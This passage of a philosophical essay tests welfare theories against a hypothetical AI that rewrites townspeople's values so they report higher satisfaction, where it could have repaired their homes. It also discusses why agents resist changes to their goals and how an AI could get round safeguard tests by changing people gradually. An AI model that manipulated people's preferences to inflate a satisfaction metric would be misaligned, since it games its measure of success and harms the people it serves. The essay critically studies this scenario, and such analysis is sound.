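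Mond's comparison of the two ways of life also raises a difficulty for John Stuart Mill's test, which Crisp quotes, that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Mond has read the forbidden books, and the rewritten townspeople remember family life and prefer resting, so they all seem to qualify as judges. One could reply that the townspeople can no longer enjoy family life and so know only one of the two pleasures as it feels now, but that would also disqualify many ordinary people who have lost interest in something.

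### Raising mood without replacing values

Huxley's government uses conditioning to determine what people care about and soma to make them feel better about whatever happens. The philosopher David Pearce proposes developing something like soma without the conditioning. His manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), on the website HedWeb, argues for abolishing suffering by biological means. Pearce wants people to feel better or worse as events go well or badly, but within a range that is always pleasant, rather than to feel maximum pleasure all the time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *David Pearce* quotes his phrase for this, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". Pearce says this is compatible with many different values.

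Suppose the AI in the town lifts everyone's mood enough to add 20 points to any rating they give by their old values. They report 70 with leaking roofs and 95 with sound ones. The gap is still 25 points, so people still want their roofs mended and the AI still gains by mending them. With a lift of 50 points, both ratings would hit the ceiling of 100. The residents might care about their roofs as much as ever, but their ratings would no longer reflect it, and the AI would have no reason to do the repairs.

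For a hedonist, the modest lift combined with repair is exactly as good as rewriting people's values, because it gives them as much pleasure. If the combination were possible in practice, it would weaken the hedonist's defence of the town, since the hedonist would have no pleasure-based reason to replace anyone's values. The hedonist would have to argue that rewriting takes fewer resources or is more reliable.

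Everyday life suggests that mood and values can be separated to some extent in a human mind, since people who recover from a low mood usually love the same relatives as before. Parfit mentions drugs after which patients report the same sensations but no longer dislike them, so the attitude towards a feeling can change while the feeling stays the same. He also recalls that Freud, near death, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Freud would not have had this reason to refuse a drug that relieved the pain and left his mind clear.

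Pearce's own view of psychology makes it harder to separate raising people's mood from changing their values. He finds "a substantial core of truth" in *psychological hedonism*, the theory that pleasure and pain drive everything people do. Buscicchi describes a strong version from the philosopher Matthew Silverstein, who holds that pleasure helps form every desire. That version is doubtful, given how many people turn down the experience machine. But if even a weaker version is right, the effect on people's values depends largely on how the AI raises mood. If every activity becomes more pleasant by the same amount, people have little reason to change what they pursue. If rest improves more than work or company, they will gradually choose more rest, and after some years their values may change to match.

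Caring about someone may also include being liable to suffer when things go badly for them. Crisp writes that caring about anything involves enjoyment and suffering that depend on how it fares. If so, a daughter who could feel no pain at her mother's death would have lost part of her attachment to her. Pearce can answer that she would still feel much worse than on an ordinary day, and that her response to the loss lies in this drop in mood, not in being miserable. It's hard to know whether a fall from bliss to mild pleasure would serve the same purpose as grief. A trial would have to raise people's mood and follow them for years to see, for example, whether they still sat with a dying parent when they could have been equally cheerful at home.

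## Whether satisfying manufactured desires makes a life better

Pearce wants people to feel better while keeping their existing desires, whereas the AI in the town gives people new desires and then fulfils them. On a desire-fulfilment theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, so the residents seem to be doing very well.

A desire is fulfilled when what the person wants happens, whether or not they find out or feel anything. Someone who wants loyal friends is better off with friends who are loyal than with friends who only seem loyal. A desire theorist can therefore explain why people refuse the experience machine without needing a list of things that everyone ought to want.

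The theory needs limits, though. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never sees him again or learns of it. The recovery hardly makes Parfit's own life go better, so he considers a version that counts only desires about one's own life, which he calls the Success Theory. Under that version, an AI could not benefit people by making them want distant things to be true that already were. A desire for quiet rest would still count, because it is about one's own life.

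### The drug that someone wants every morning

Parfit's best-known objection to adding up desires involves an addictive drug. He imagines injecting someone with it, after which she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become painful if she went an hour without a dose, but she has a lifetime's supply and never has to wait. The rest of her life goes on as before. She didn't want to become addicted, and she always regrets it a little, because she dislikes the idea and has to remember to carry the drug around.

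A *summative* theory adds up the strengths of the desires a person fulfils and subtracts the strengths of those she doesn't. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 8 and the wish not to be addicted has a strength of 3. The table counts that wish every day, as often as it counts the morning desire.

| Desire | Each day | Over a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Another dose (fulfilled) | +8 | +2,920 |
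| Not to be addicted (unfulfilled) | −3 | −1,095 |
| Total | **+5** | **+1,825** |

On this theory, Parfit has made her better off. The numbers are invented, but the result is the same whenever the craving is stronger than the regret. An AI that maximised the total would have a reason to inject everyone, and a stronger reason to design a drug that people wanted every hour.

Parfit shows that we would go too far if we repaired the theory by ignoring desires that a person would rather not have. On his account, an experience is painful because the person having it wants it to stop. Someone in agony would rather not have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be in pain. If the theory ignored the desire, it would imply that her agony isn't bad for her.

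His own solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Her desire for this morning's dose is local, but her preference not to be an addict is global, and she took all the mornings into account when she formed it. If only global preferences count, the drug makes her life worse.

It isn't always clear which preferences are global. Chris Heathwood, a philosopher who defends summative theories, points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that the addict could also consider a single injection as a whole. Parfit's youthful hope of becoming a philosopher was a large ambition, but it wasn't about his whole life.

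### People who regret nothing

Even if global preferences were perfectly defined, they would not settle what to think of the town. The addict can object to what Parfit did because the drug leaves her view of her life alone, whereas rewriting people's values changes that view. A resident who used to think her family was the most important thing in her life now thinks a life of quiet rest is the best she could have. This is a global preference, it is satisfied, and she has no regrets.

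Parfit discusses a much smaller conflict of this kind, in which he can spend an evening reading *King Lear* or go to a party and won't regret either choice. His lack of regret can't prove that he chose the better evening, because then each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how strong the two preferences would be. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gives him the better evening.

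In the town, people with the old values prefer repair by 65 points (75 to 10), and people with the new values prefer rewriting by 65 (95 to 30). Even if the points mean the same thing to both groups, Parfit's test favours neither outcome. The AI could easily break the tie in favour of rewriting by making people slightly fonder of rest. Nobody adjusts Parfit's feelings about parties to win the comparison, but the AI can choose how strong the new preferences will be.

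In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke explains how someone could get around a person's wish to keep their present values. Ann wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. Removing the ambition first would frustrate her second wish, but someone who removes the second wish first can then remove the ambition without frustrating any wish she still has. Ann could also have a preference that nobody change *that very preference*, and removing it would necessarily frustrate it. But Zinke notes that this would be one frustrated preference weighed against all the satisfied ones that followed.

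A desire theorist could reply that desires still count after an AI has deleted them. Parfit thinks that a man's wish to be a good parent can count after his death, and it would be odd if a desire could count after the person dies but not after he stops having it. If deleted desires still count, the residents' new lives would frustrate many of them. But then wishes that people have outgrown would also count, such as a child's wish to drive a train.

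Zinke's extreme case of satisfying people by changing them is a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes every preference that the world doesn't satisfy and makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, they strongly want that to be true. The Success Theory would exclude that desire, but not a strong desire to live under the leaking roof one already has. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) treats such desires as a general problem for desire theories, because these theories need a rule for combining many desires into a measure of welfare.

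Zinke finds it counterintuitive that everyone ought to plug into such a machine, but doesn't conclude that changing people's preferences is always wrong. In one example, Ann has a terrible singing voice, so her parents might do well to interest her in painting. In another, she wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to go together, so they can't both be satisfied unless someone's preference changes.

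These cases suggest the rule that one should satisfy people's actual preferences where possible and change them only where it isn't. Under that rule, the AI should repair the town, since it can. But Zinke doubts that someone who cares only about the total amount of satisfied preference has any reason to accept the rule. The rule seems to depend on the value of people shaping their own preferences, which is different from the value of getting what they want.

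### Heathwood's defence

Heathwood doesn't think desire theorists need Parfit's repair, because he doubts that the addiction case makes sense. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows it is happening and still wants it while it happens, yet supposedly feels no pleasure. But on Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. And if the drug is pleasant, harmless and always available, wanting it every morning is much like wanting coffee. Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" is misleading here, because real addiction causes distress or harm.

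The addict still wishes she weren't addicted. Heathwood compares her to someone whose severe religious upbringing makes him wish he didn't enjoy certain innocent pleasures. It would be best for him to lose that wish. If he can't, he may as well have the pleasures and put up with the weaker wish to be without them.

This is a good reply to the addiction case, but the town case is harder. The coffee drinker and the addict gain a desire and keep the rest of their lives, while the town's residents lose nearly everything they used to want. One could agree that a harmless new craving benefits someone and still deny that it makes up for losing her children.

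Heathwood also considers a replacement, and accepts the consequences. In a case he calls the Brand-New Life, an eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You would never see your present friends or family again. But a "complacency pill" would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Your present life is decent, with some disappointments, and the new one would fulfil far more of your desires.

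Heathwood says he wouldn't contemplate accepting the offer, but that the new life would be better for him. He thinks judging every possible life by the desires a person has in her actual life gives worse results. Suppose someone always eats the same dull meal and has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine that she would love. Judged by her present desires, the dull meal is better for her. This approach also makes the value of the Brand-New Life depend on whether you choose it, since it would be the better life if you accepted and the worse one if you refused.

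The food example differs from the pill in a way that weakens the comparison. The diner comes to want the new food because of how it tastes, so her desire is some evidence that the food suits her. The pill would make her want any city the billionaire chose, so her desire would be no evidence that the city suits her. Heathwood can answer that fulfilling a desire is good for someone wherever the desire came from, but someone who finds the pill disturbing is unlikely to accept that.

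He also holds that it can be rational to turn down a life that would be better for you, but leaves open what would make it rational. People might refuse out of loyalty to their families, or because they want to live by their own values even if that leaves them somewhat worse off. If either is a good reason, then even on Heathwood's theory people in the town could have had good reason to refuse the change, and the AI took that choice away, though he would still have to say that it left them better off.

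### Whether the satisfaction or the thing itself is good

A mother whose son is ill wants him to get well. If a doctor offered to rid her of that desire, she would not see this as another way to get what she wanted, because she cares about her son's health, not about having one more satisfied preference.

In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) debate what preference utilitarians, who think we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, should consider valuable. Österberg defends the *satisfaction* reading, on which it is good that people's preferences are satisfied. Rabinowicz defends the *object* reading, on which the things people prefer are good.

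They link each reading to a way of caring about others. A benevolent spectator wishes everyone well without sharing their aims, and so wants their preferences satisfied, whatever they are. A participant imagines being each person in turn, takes on that person's aims, and so comes to value the desired things themselves. McNaughton and Garrard (1996), in a review of the paper, doubt the first link, because a spectator detached enough not to care about anything people want has no obvious reason to care whether they get it.

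The two readings usually recommend the same actions, since satisfying a preference usually means bringing about the thing preferred. They differ, as van Roojen (1996) explains, when people no longer prefer what they prefer now. In Rabinowicz's example, we want the rain forests to survive even in a future where nobody cares about them. On the object reading, their survival in that future would be good even though it would satisfy no one, whereas on the satisfaction reading, people in that future should get whatever they want instead.

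The rewritten town is such a future. On the satisfaction reading, it is a success because the residents want rest and have it. On the object reading, health, family, work and homes are what matter, because people prefer them when the AI starts, and the rewritten town has little of them.

But the object reading doesn't protect everything that people used to want. Someone may want the chess club to stay open only as long as she enjoys chess, but she probably wants her children to be safe even if she stops caring about them. So the AI would do little harm by ending her interest in chess, and a great deal by ending her concern for her children if they suffered as a result.

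The object reading also doesn't settle which preferences, old or new, identify the good things once people's preferences have changed. Rabinowicz contrasts the preferences people actually have with those they would have in other circumstances, but the town's residents actually have both sets, the old preferences first and the new ones later. If they adopted the object reading after the rewriting, they could conclude that rest is good and would have been good all along.

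Both reviews add that the object reading isn't really about welfare. McNaughton and Garrard point out that although it uses preferences to identify what is valuable, it implies that a world where nobody has any preferences could still be valuable. They quote Torbjörn Tännsjö, the hedonist from the previous section, who considers it an objective list theory combined with a theory of where value comes from. The object reading can therefore support the judgement that the rewritten town is a worse *place* without settling whether its residents have worse lives.

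On one theory of welfare, the things a person desires make up her good. Van Weelden (2018) defends a view of this kind in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*. If Ronnie wants to dance, then dancing is good for him. His desire explains why dancing is good but isn't part of what is good. Van Weelden thinks this fits Ronnie's own outlook better than the rival view, on which the good thing is the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. But he grants that the two views may always agree on how well off a person is. In the version he discusses, dancing is good for Ronnie only if he wants to dance. If the present desires of the residents of the rewritten town determine what is good for them, they are as well off on Van Weelden's view as on the rival view.

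### Whether a new satisfied desire is a gain

The philosopher Christoph Fehige rejects an assumption shared by Parfit's summative theorist and Heathwood, that it is good for someone to have an extra desire if she fulfils it. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues for *antifrustrationism*, the view that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal. A passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* sums up the view: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

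On Fehige's view, the craving the addict satisfies each morning adds nothing to her welfare, but her regret still counts against it. With the numbers used above, the drug lowers her welfare by 3 points a day instead of raising it by 5. Parfit also concludes that the drug makes her worse off, but Fehige doesn't have to separate global preferences from local ones to reach that verdict.

The view is less helpful in the town's case. Suppose the gap between a reported score and 100 measures how frustrated people feel with their lives.

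| What the AI does | Reported satisfaction | Remaining frustration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Repairs the town | 75 | 25 |
| Rewrites people's values | 95 | **5** |

An AI that minimised frustration would still change everyone's desires, because removing desires that are hard to satisfy reduces frustration, even though adding satisfied ones does not. It might do even better by leaving people with no desires at all, which on Fehige's view is as good as satisfying every desire they have. To avoid these results, Fehige would have to count the old desires as frustrated even after the AI had removed them.

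Some people will also think that the view undervalues ordinary satisfactions. On this view, a woman who loves music and often hears it is no better off, as far as preferences go, than a woman who is indifferent to music. Anyone who thinks the first woman is better off must explain this by her pleasure or the value of the music itself, or accept that acquiring and fulfilling a desire can improve a life.

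### Sour grapes

People also come to want less without an AI's help. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which narrow to fit the options a person has. If the fox's preferences were all that mattered, nobody would harm him by keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't reach them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

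In the fable itself, the fox comes to believe something false about the grapes and may like sweet fruit as much as ever. Elster is interested in wants that change in a similar way, without the person noticing. He contrasts this with what he calls character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He argued that people who live with lasting hardship often learn to enjoy small comforts and to want only what seems possible. He cited a survey taken in 1944, a year after a great famine in Bengal, in which 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The survey covered health, not desires, and the widows may have expected less or been less willing to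 complain. Either way, their answers were a poor guide to how they were doing. Sen proposed judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly and read, instead of by how satisfied they are.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this approach in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Then they began to demand improvements. They had accepted their conditions partly because they did not know they could expect anything better.

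Others worry that this reasoning discredits too many preferences. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that people often have good reason to act on a preference they formed by adjusting to their circumstances, provided they would endorse it on reflection. A man who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to love teaching has an adaptive preference, but few people would say his love of teaching doesn't count. Zinke cites Bruckner to support the view that Ann, who can't sing, should adapt her ambitions.

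Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns outsiders against assuming that deprivation has damaged people's judgement. A woman who gives her husband and sons the best food may value her own health but depend on the men's goodwill. Her behaviour is then poor evidence of what she wants, because she has so few options. Khader keeps the idea of an adaptive preference, but restricts it to preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up if their conditions improved and they had a chance to reconsider. She wants outsiders to identify these preferences together with the people who hold them.

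### How far the comparison with AI goes

The fox's case resembles the town's in an important way. The residents no longer mind their leaking roofs because the AI chose to change what they value instead of fixing the roofs. Their indifference can't justify that choice, because the choice caused it. Sen's argument also applies to the AI's survey, since reported satisfaction can rise because people are getting more or because they have come to want less.

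But unlike the fox, which can't reach the grapes, the AI could have mended the roofs. Much of the case for adaptive preferences is that they spare people from longing for things they will never have. That is a good reason for Ann to take up painting, but it doesn't excuse the AI, which could largely have satisfied the residents' old desires.

The town's residents also meet Bruckner's condition too easily. They would endorse their love of rest on reflection, but they would be reflecting with values the AI had given them. The teacher who once wanted to be a footballer probably still has most of his other values, and can use them to judge whether teaching is worthwhile. To exclude the town, the condition would have to require that whoever supplied the preference did not also supply the standards for judging it.

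When poverty changes people's desires, moreover, nobody is selecting the desires that will make them report the highest satisfaction. Earlier desires often remain partly intact, so better conditions and new information can bring them back. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, wanted clean water once they thought they could get it. The residents already know that medicine and sound houses are possible, and if the rewriting was thorough, offering them these things would not make them want them again. Khader's test would therefore miss the cases where desires were rewritten most completely.

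Her warning still matters to anyone who inspects the town. Some residents may always have wanted a quiet life, and others may be resting because they are exhausted. An inspector who dismissed everyone's contentment as the AI's work would wrong these residents. To tell them apart from the rest, the inspector would need to know what each person had cared about before.

An AI could also produce adaptive preferences without altering people's brains or arguing with them. Suppose it closed the town's clinics and let the roofs leak. Over the years, people might stop hoping for anything better, and their satisfaction might recover. They would be much like the fox, except that the AI would have put the grapes out of reach. Khader's test could work here, because reopening the clinics would show whether people still wanted them.

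## Which values should judge the change

An inspector with a full record of what each resident used to care about could tell who had changed, but she would still have to decide which values to judge the change by. By the old values, repairing the town scores 75 and rewriting people's values scores 10. By the new ones, repair scores 30 and rewriting scores 95. She could combine the two, or ask what people would want if they had thought longer and known more. Or she could take the *realist* view that some lives are better than others regardless of what anyone values.

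### The old values and the pill

Work on artificial agents offers an argument for judging the change by the old values. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then act against everything it originally wanted, so while it still loves books, it has a reason to prevent the change. An agent chooses actions by their expected consequences, and one consequence of changing its goals is that its future self will pursue something else. It has to judge that consequence by its present goals because it doesn't have the new ones yet.

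Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded MIRI, makes the same argument using Gandhi as an example. In a retelling by the LessWrong user erratio, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. He refuses because he knows that he would feel fine about murder afterwards, and he doesn't want his future self to do things that his present self couldn't accept.

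If someone offered the townspeople a pill that made them want only quiet rest, they could reason the same way. They would compare 75 with 10 and refuse, because the 95 only measures how happy they would be as people they don't want to become.

This reasoning doesn't rule out every change of goals. Omohundro lists three exceptions, two of which he considers unlikely in practice. In the first, an agent deletes parts of its goals that take up too much memory. In the second, its goals refer to themselves, as when an agent wants the goal stored inside it to have a particular value. The third, which he finds more interesting and credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. An agent might make itself value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and let others know so that they leave it alone.

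People commonly have goals about their own values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. If he spends time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he would like, his values will move towards hers. His present values therefore give him a reason to see her. So people who judge by their old values can still welcome some changes to them.

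### Old values that deserved to change

The pill argument explains why agents protect their values, but it doesn't show whether those values deserve protection. Suppose someone had offered a slaveholder in 1800 a pill that would make him care about the people he enslaved as his equals. He would have expected to free them and lose his fortune, which would have been a disaster by the values he had. If Gandhi's reasoning settles what should happen, the slaveholder would have been right to refuse.

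Some slaveholders may already have cared about fairness and been mistaken about the people they enslaved, so their old values, properly applied, would have condemned slavery. But we would then be judging them by what they would have thought on reflection, not by the values they had, and we could not use the same argument against a slaveholder whose values were consistently cruel.

A less extreme case shows how easily we favour earlier values because we happen to share them. Pettigrew's Fernando can now irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows he will want the money for other things when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should do it. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the example. Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but expects to prefer charity once she retires. By the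 same argument, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits now. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better.

### Whether the preference for old values is a bias

People may also favour their old values simply because they are used to them. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a test for status quo bias, which they introduce with the example of enhancing human intelligence. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise intelligence should say whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she is claiming that the present level happens to be about the best of a wide range of possible levels. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so she should give a reason for believing it. A passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test* adds that people can often give such a reason.

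Suppose the townspeople don't want the AI to make them care less about work, but don't want it to make them care more either. They can say it's no coincidence that their current values seem best to them, since any set of values tends to look best by its own standards. But the slaveholder could say the same, and so could the residents after the rewriting. This answer explains why people want to keep their values, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree with them.

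A better answer is that the townspeople have built marriages, friendships and careers around their present values, so a large change in either direction would damage what they have built. This applies less to small changes. Many people would probably like to be more patient or less envious, which means they don't think their present values are the best possible.

The test therefore casts doubt on the belief that people's current values are exactly right. But it gives little support to rewriting them, because the best values could differ somewhat from the current ones without resembling a desire only for rest.

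The people of an imaginary town have always wanted only quiet rest, much as Huxley's citizens have always liked their lives. If an AI offered to make the townspeople care about families, work and music, they would refuse, by Gandhi's reasoning. Anyone who thinks they should accept needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the townspeople want, and anyone who agrees with their refusal is defending whatever values people already have.

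### The case for the new values

Once the change is complete, the people who have to live in the town all hold the new values, and nobody wants the old life back. It may seem strange to judge their lives bad by values that none of them hold.

Pettigrew gives a comic example of what can go wrong if we ignore future preferences. His brother, who hated broccoli, saw no reason to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. He overlooked that he would enjoy broccoli by the time he was eating it. But Pettigrew explains that his brother valued enjoyable food all along and only the food he enjoyed would change, so his old values already favoured learning to like broccoli. Anyone defending the new values in the town has to extend the lesson about future preferences to things people care about for their own sake.

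Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, makes this kind of argument about prudence, meaning what is best for oneself. Suppose you know that you will prefer to be single if you marry, and to be married if you stay single. Bykvist holds that what counts is how you would feel about a life while living it, not how you would feel about it without ever living it. So you should compare how much you would like marriage when married with how much you would like single life when single.

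Applying Bykvist's principle simply to the town means comparing the 95 that people report after the rewriting with the 75 they report after repair, which is also the comparison the AI makes. But the principle is about a person choosing for herself, and someone choosing her own spouse is not choosing new values because they are easy to satisfy.

An online discussion of AI and changing values illustrates the problem with relying on later approval. Karl, a vegan, knows that a hypnotist could make him believe that eating meat is morally better, and that he would then be glad of the change and think his former self a moral fool. He still doesn't want to be hypnotised. The hypnotist could win the same approval by changing Karl's values in any other direction, so Karl's approval would be no evidence that the change was good.

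People don't always approve afterwards, however. Pettigrew's Cheragh wants to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would later wish she hadn't written it. But an AI trying to maximise approval would avoid changes like Cheragh's and look for changes like Karl's.

In the discussion, Karl replied that he had often changed his mind after reading or hearing a good argument, and was glad he had. His values are connected, so a new one might fit better with the rest, and he might discover this by learning something. That suggests judging a new value by the values the change left alone. Gandhi's pill would probably fail this test, because his compassion would still count against murder. But if a change rewrote someone's values thoroughly, there would be no unchanged values left to judge the new ones by.

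### Approval before and after

Governments face a small version of this problem with *nudges*, which change how people see their options without removing any of them, for example by listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects later judge themselves better off. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection from the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein. Some choices lead to what Paul calls *personally transformative* experiences, which change a person's values. If a government nudged someone who preferred to remain childless into adopting, he would probably come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. The nudge would pass the test because it had changed his values.

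An obvious improvement is to ask people before the change as well as after. The AI would fail that test in the town. But Pettigrew shows that approval at both times isn't always enough, using a case with roughly these scores:

| When the person is asked | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

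Before adopting, the person prefers to adopt, and afterwards he is glad he did, since 12 is more than 8. Yet he gives up a life that he would have gone on rating at 120 for one that he rates at 12. Pettigrew thinks the person would do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret. An AI that talked people into wanting a change and made sure they preferred the result could therefore win their approval both before and after the change, and still leave them much worse off.

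### Combining the old and new values

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions on behalf of the group, much as a chief executive does for a company. An outcome's overall score is a weighted average of the scores that the different selves give it:

*U* = *α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ

Here *U*₁ is the score that the first self gives the outcome, *α*₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

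If the old and new values always count equally, repair and rewriting tie in the town case. Repair scores (75 + 30)/2 = 52.5, rewriting scores (10 + 95)/2 = 52.5, and doing nothing scores 45. Counting the 30 is odd, though, because nobody ever has the values that produce it if the AI repairs the town. Pettigrew's rule breaks the tie by counting only the selves that exist in the outcome being scored.

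| Whose values count | Repair | Rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old values | **75** | 10 |
| New values | 30 | **95** |
| Both, equally, in every outcome | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Both, equally, but only where they exist | **75** | 52.5 |

Under the rule in the last row, rewriting still scores higher than repair if the new values get more than 65/85, or about 76%, of the total weight. If the weights depend on how many years a person holds each set of values, the AI would have a reason to rewrite young residents' values but mend old residents' roofs. For a resident who has ten years with her old values and forty with her new ones, rewriting scores 78 points, three more than repair. For a resident who has forty years with his old values and ten with his new ones, it scores only 27.

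Pettigrew rejects giving every self equal weight because of what he calls the Stoic objection, after the Stoics' practice of training themselves to want less. With equal weights, someone living under oppression could have most reason to learn to value the oppression, even if she could reduce it. He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to one's present values, and none to selves whose values one finds morally abhorrent. The rewritten residents share so little with their former selves that they would get little weight, so this approach would clearly favor repair.

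To support this, he uses Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who arranges to give the peasants the estates he will inherit. He expects to lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise not to release him from the arrangement, even if he asks. Years later he asks, and Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an ethically important sense he is not the man she made the promise to. Fernanda's case makes the story less convincing as a general defence of earlier values, since many readers will side with the young nobleman because they prefer his politics.

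Burri also objects that the purely rational part of the theory requires only that the weights add up to 1. A resident could give 80% of the weight to her future self, and so accept the rewriting, without being irrational by that standard. Whether she should accept it therefore depends on further reasons for choosing the weights.

Very strong new values could also outweigh the old ones. Pettigrew's revised test for nudges requires that a change come out ahead on these combined scores both before and after it happens. In one of his examples, a man rates childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 if he had a child. If he gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, parenthood gets 38 points, and a government may nudge him towards it. With the same weights, rewriting the town gets only 31.25 points and fails. But if the satisfaction scale had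 no upper limit, an AI could pass the first half of the test by making people rate rest at 271 points instead of 95. Pettigrew gives distant values less weight to prevent this, but an AI could get around that by changing people slightly each year, so that next year's self was always close to this year's. People who approved one step at a time might miss a danger they would have seen if they had considered the whole course at the start.

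Perhaps, then, values that exist only because of the rewriting shouldn't count at all. If the AI never creates a desire for nothing but rest, nobody is left with that desire unsatisfied. But suppose ambitious townspeople would approve of becoming tireless workers, and would hate their lives once the AI had changed them. Their misery should surely count against the change, even though they would judge their lives by values the AI had created.

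One could count the complaints that a change would create but not the approval. Some philosophers similarly hold that a child's likely misery is a reason not to have it, but its likely happiness is no reason to have it. This rule forbids changing the town's values. It is harder to accept for ordinary choices, because it also implies that a man's later love for his adopted child was no reason to adopt. The rule is easier to defend when applied to an AI that picks people's new values to gain their approval than when applied to people deciding about their own lives.

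### What people would want on reflection

The slaveholder might have condemned slavery if he had known more and thought harder. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred the box he asked for wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was his *volition*. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want if he

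- knew more, as Fred would if he knew which box held the diamond;
- thought faster, and so found better plans than his first idea;
- were more the person he wished he was;
- had developed further in the company of other people, instead of alone.

To illustrate the wish to be a better person, Yudkowsky describes Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If the AI works out what Fred would want with less hatred, it wouldn't count killing Steve as part of his volition, because he would be horrified by that decision.

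The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, giving more weight to strong, settled ones. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI should also be more cautious when it can't predict what someone would want, when their wishes contradict each other, or when their present self would find the result hard to understand.

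This caution applies more to imposing things than to preventing them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same rule, the AI shouldn't impose a life of quiet rest on townspeople who found the idea baffling, even if their extrapolated selves favoured it.

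Extrapolated volition is a better standard than the old values because it lets people outgrow their mistakes. But the AI has to start from somebody's present mind, so the result isn't neutral between the old values and the new ones. The AI might find that the residents would want better medicine and fairer work if it started from their minds before the rewriting, but only softer beds if it started from their minds afterwards.

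Reflection also changes people's values, and someone has to judge whether it improves them. Pettigrew asks whether we would judge that by the old values or the new ones. He grants that reflection can remove contradictions, but doubts that we can make sense of the idea that it improves values that are already rational. Yudkowsky answers in part that people's own wishes should determine how the AI extrapolates their values. That gives them some control over what counts as an improvement, but they would still use their old values to decide.

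### Whether reflection could lead to the electrodes

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, worries that human values may be too incoherent for any such process to work. He imagines a future in which everyone lies in bed on life support while electrodes constantly stimulate their brains' pleasure centres. He thinks nearly everyone would reject it because people would have nothing left to strive for. So we want a future, *F*₁, in which we do have something to strive for, which means our lives in *F*₁ lack something. Let *F*₂ be the same except that we have the missing thing. *F*₂ must be better, or the thing wouldn't have been worth striving for. If *F*₂ still lacks something, there is a better future *F*₃, and so on.

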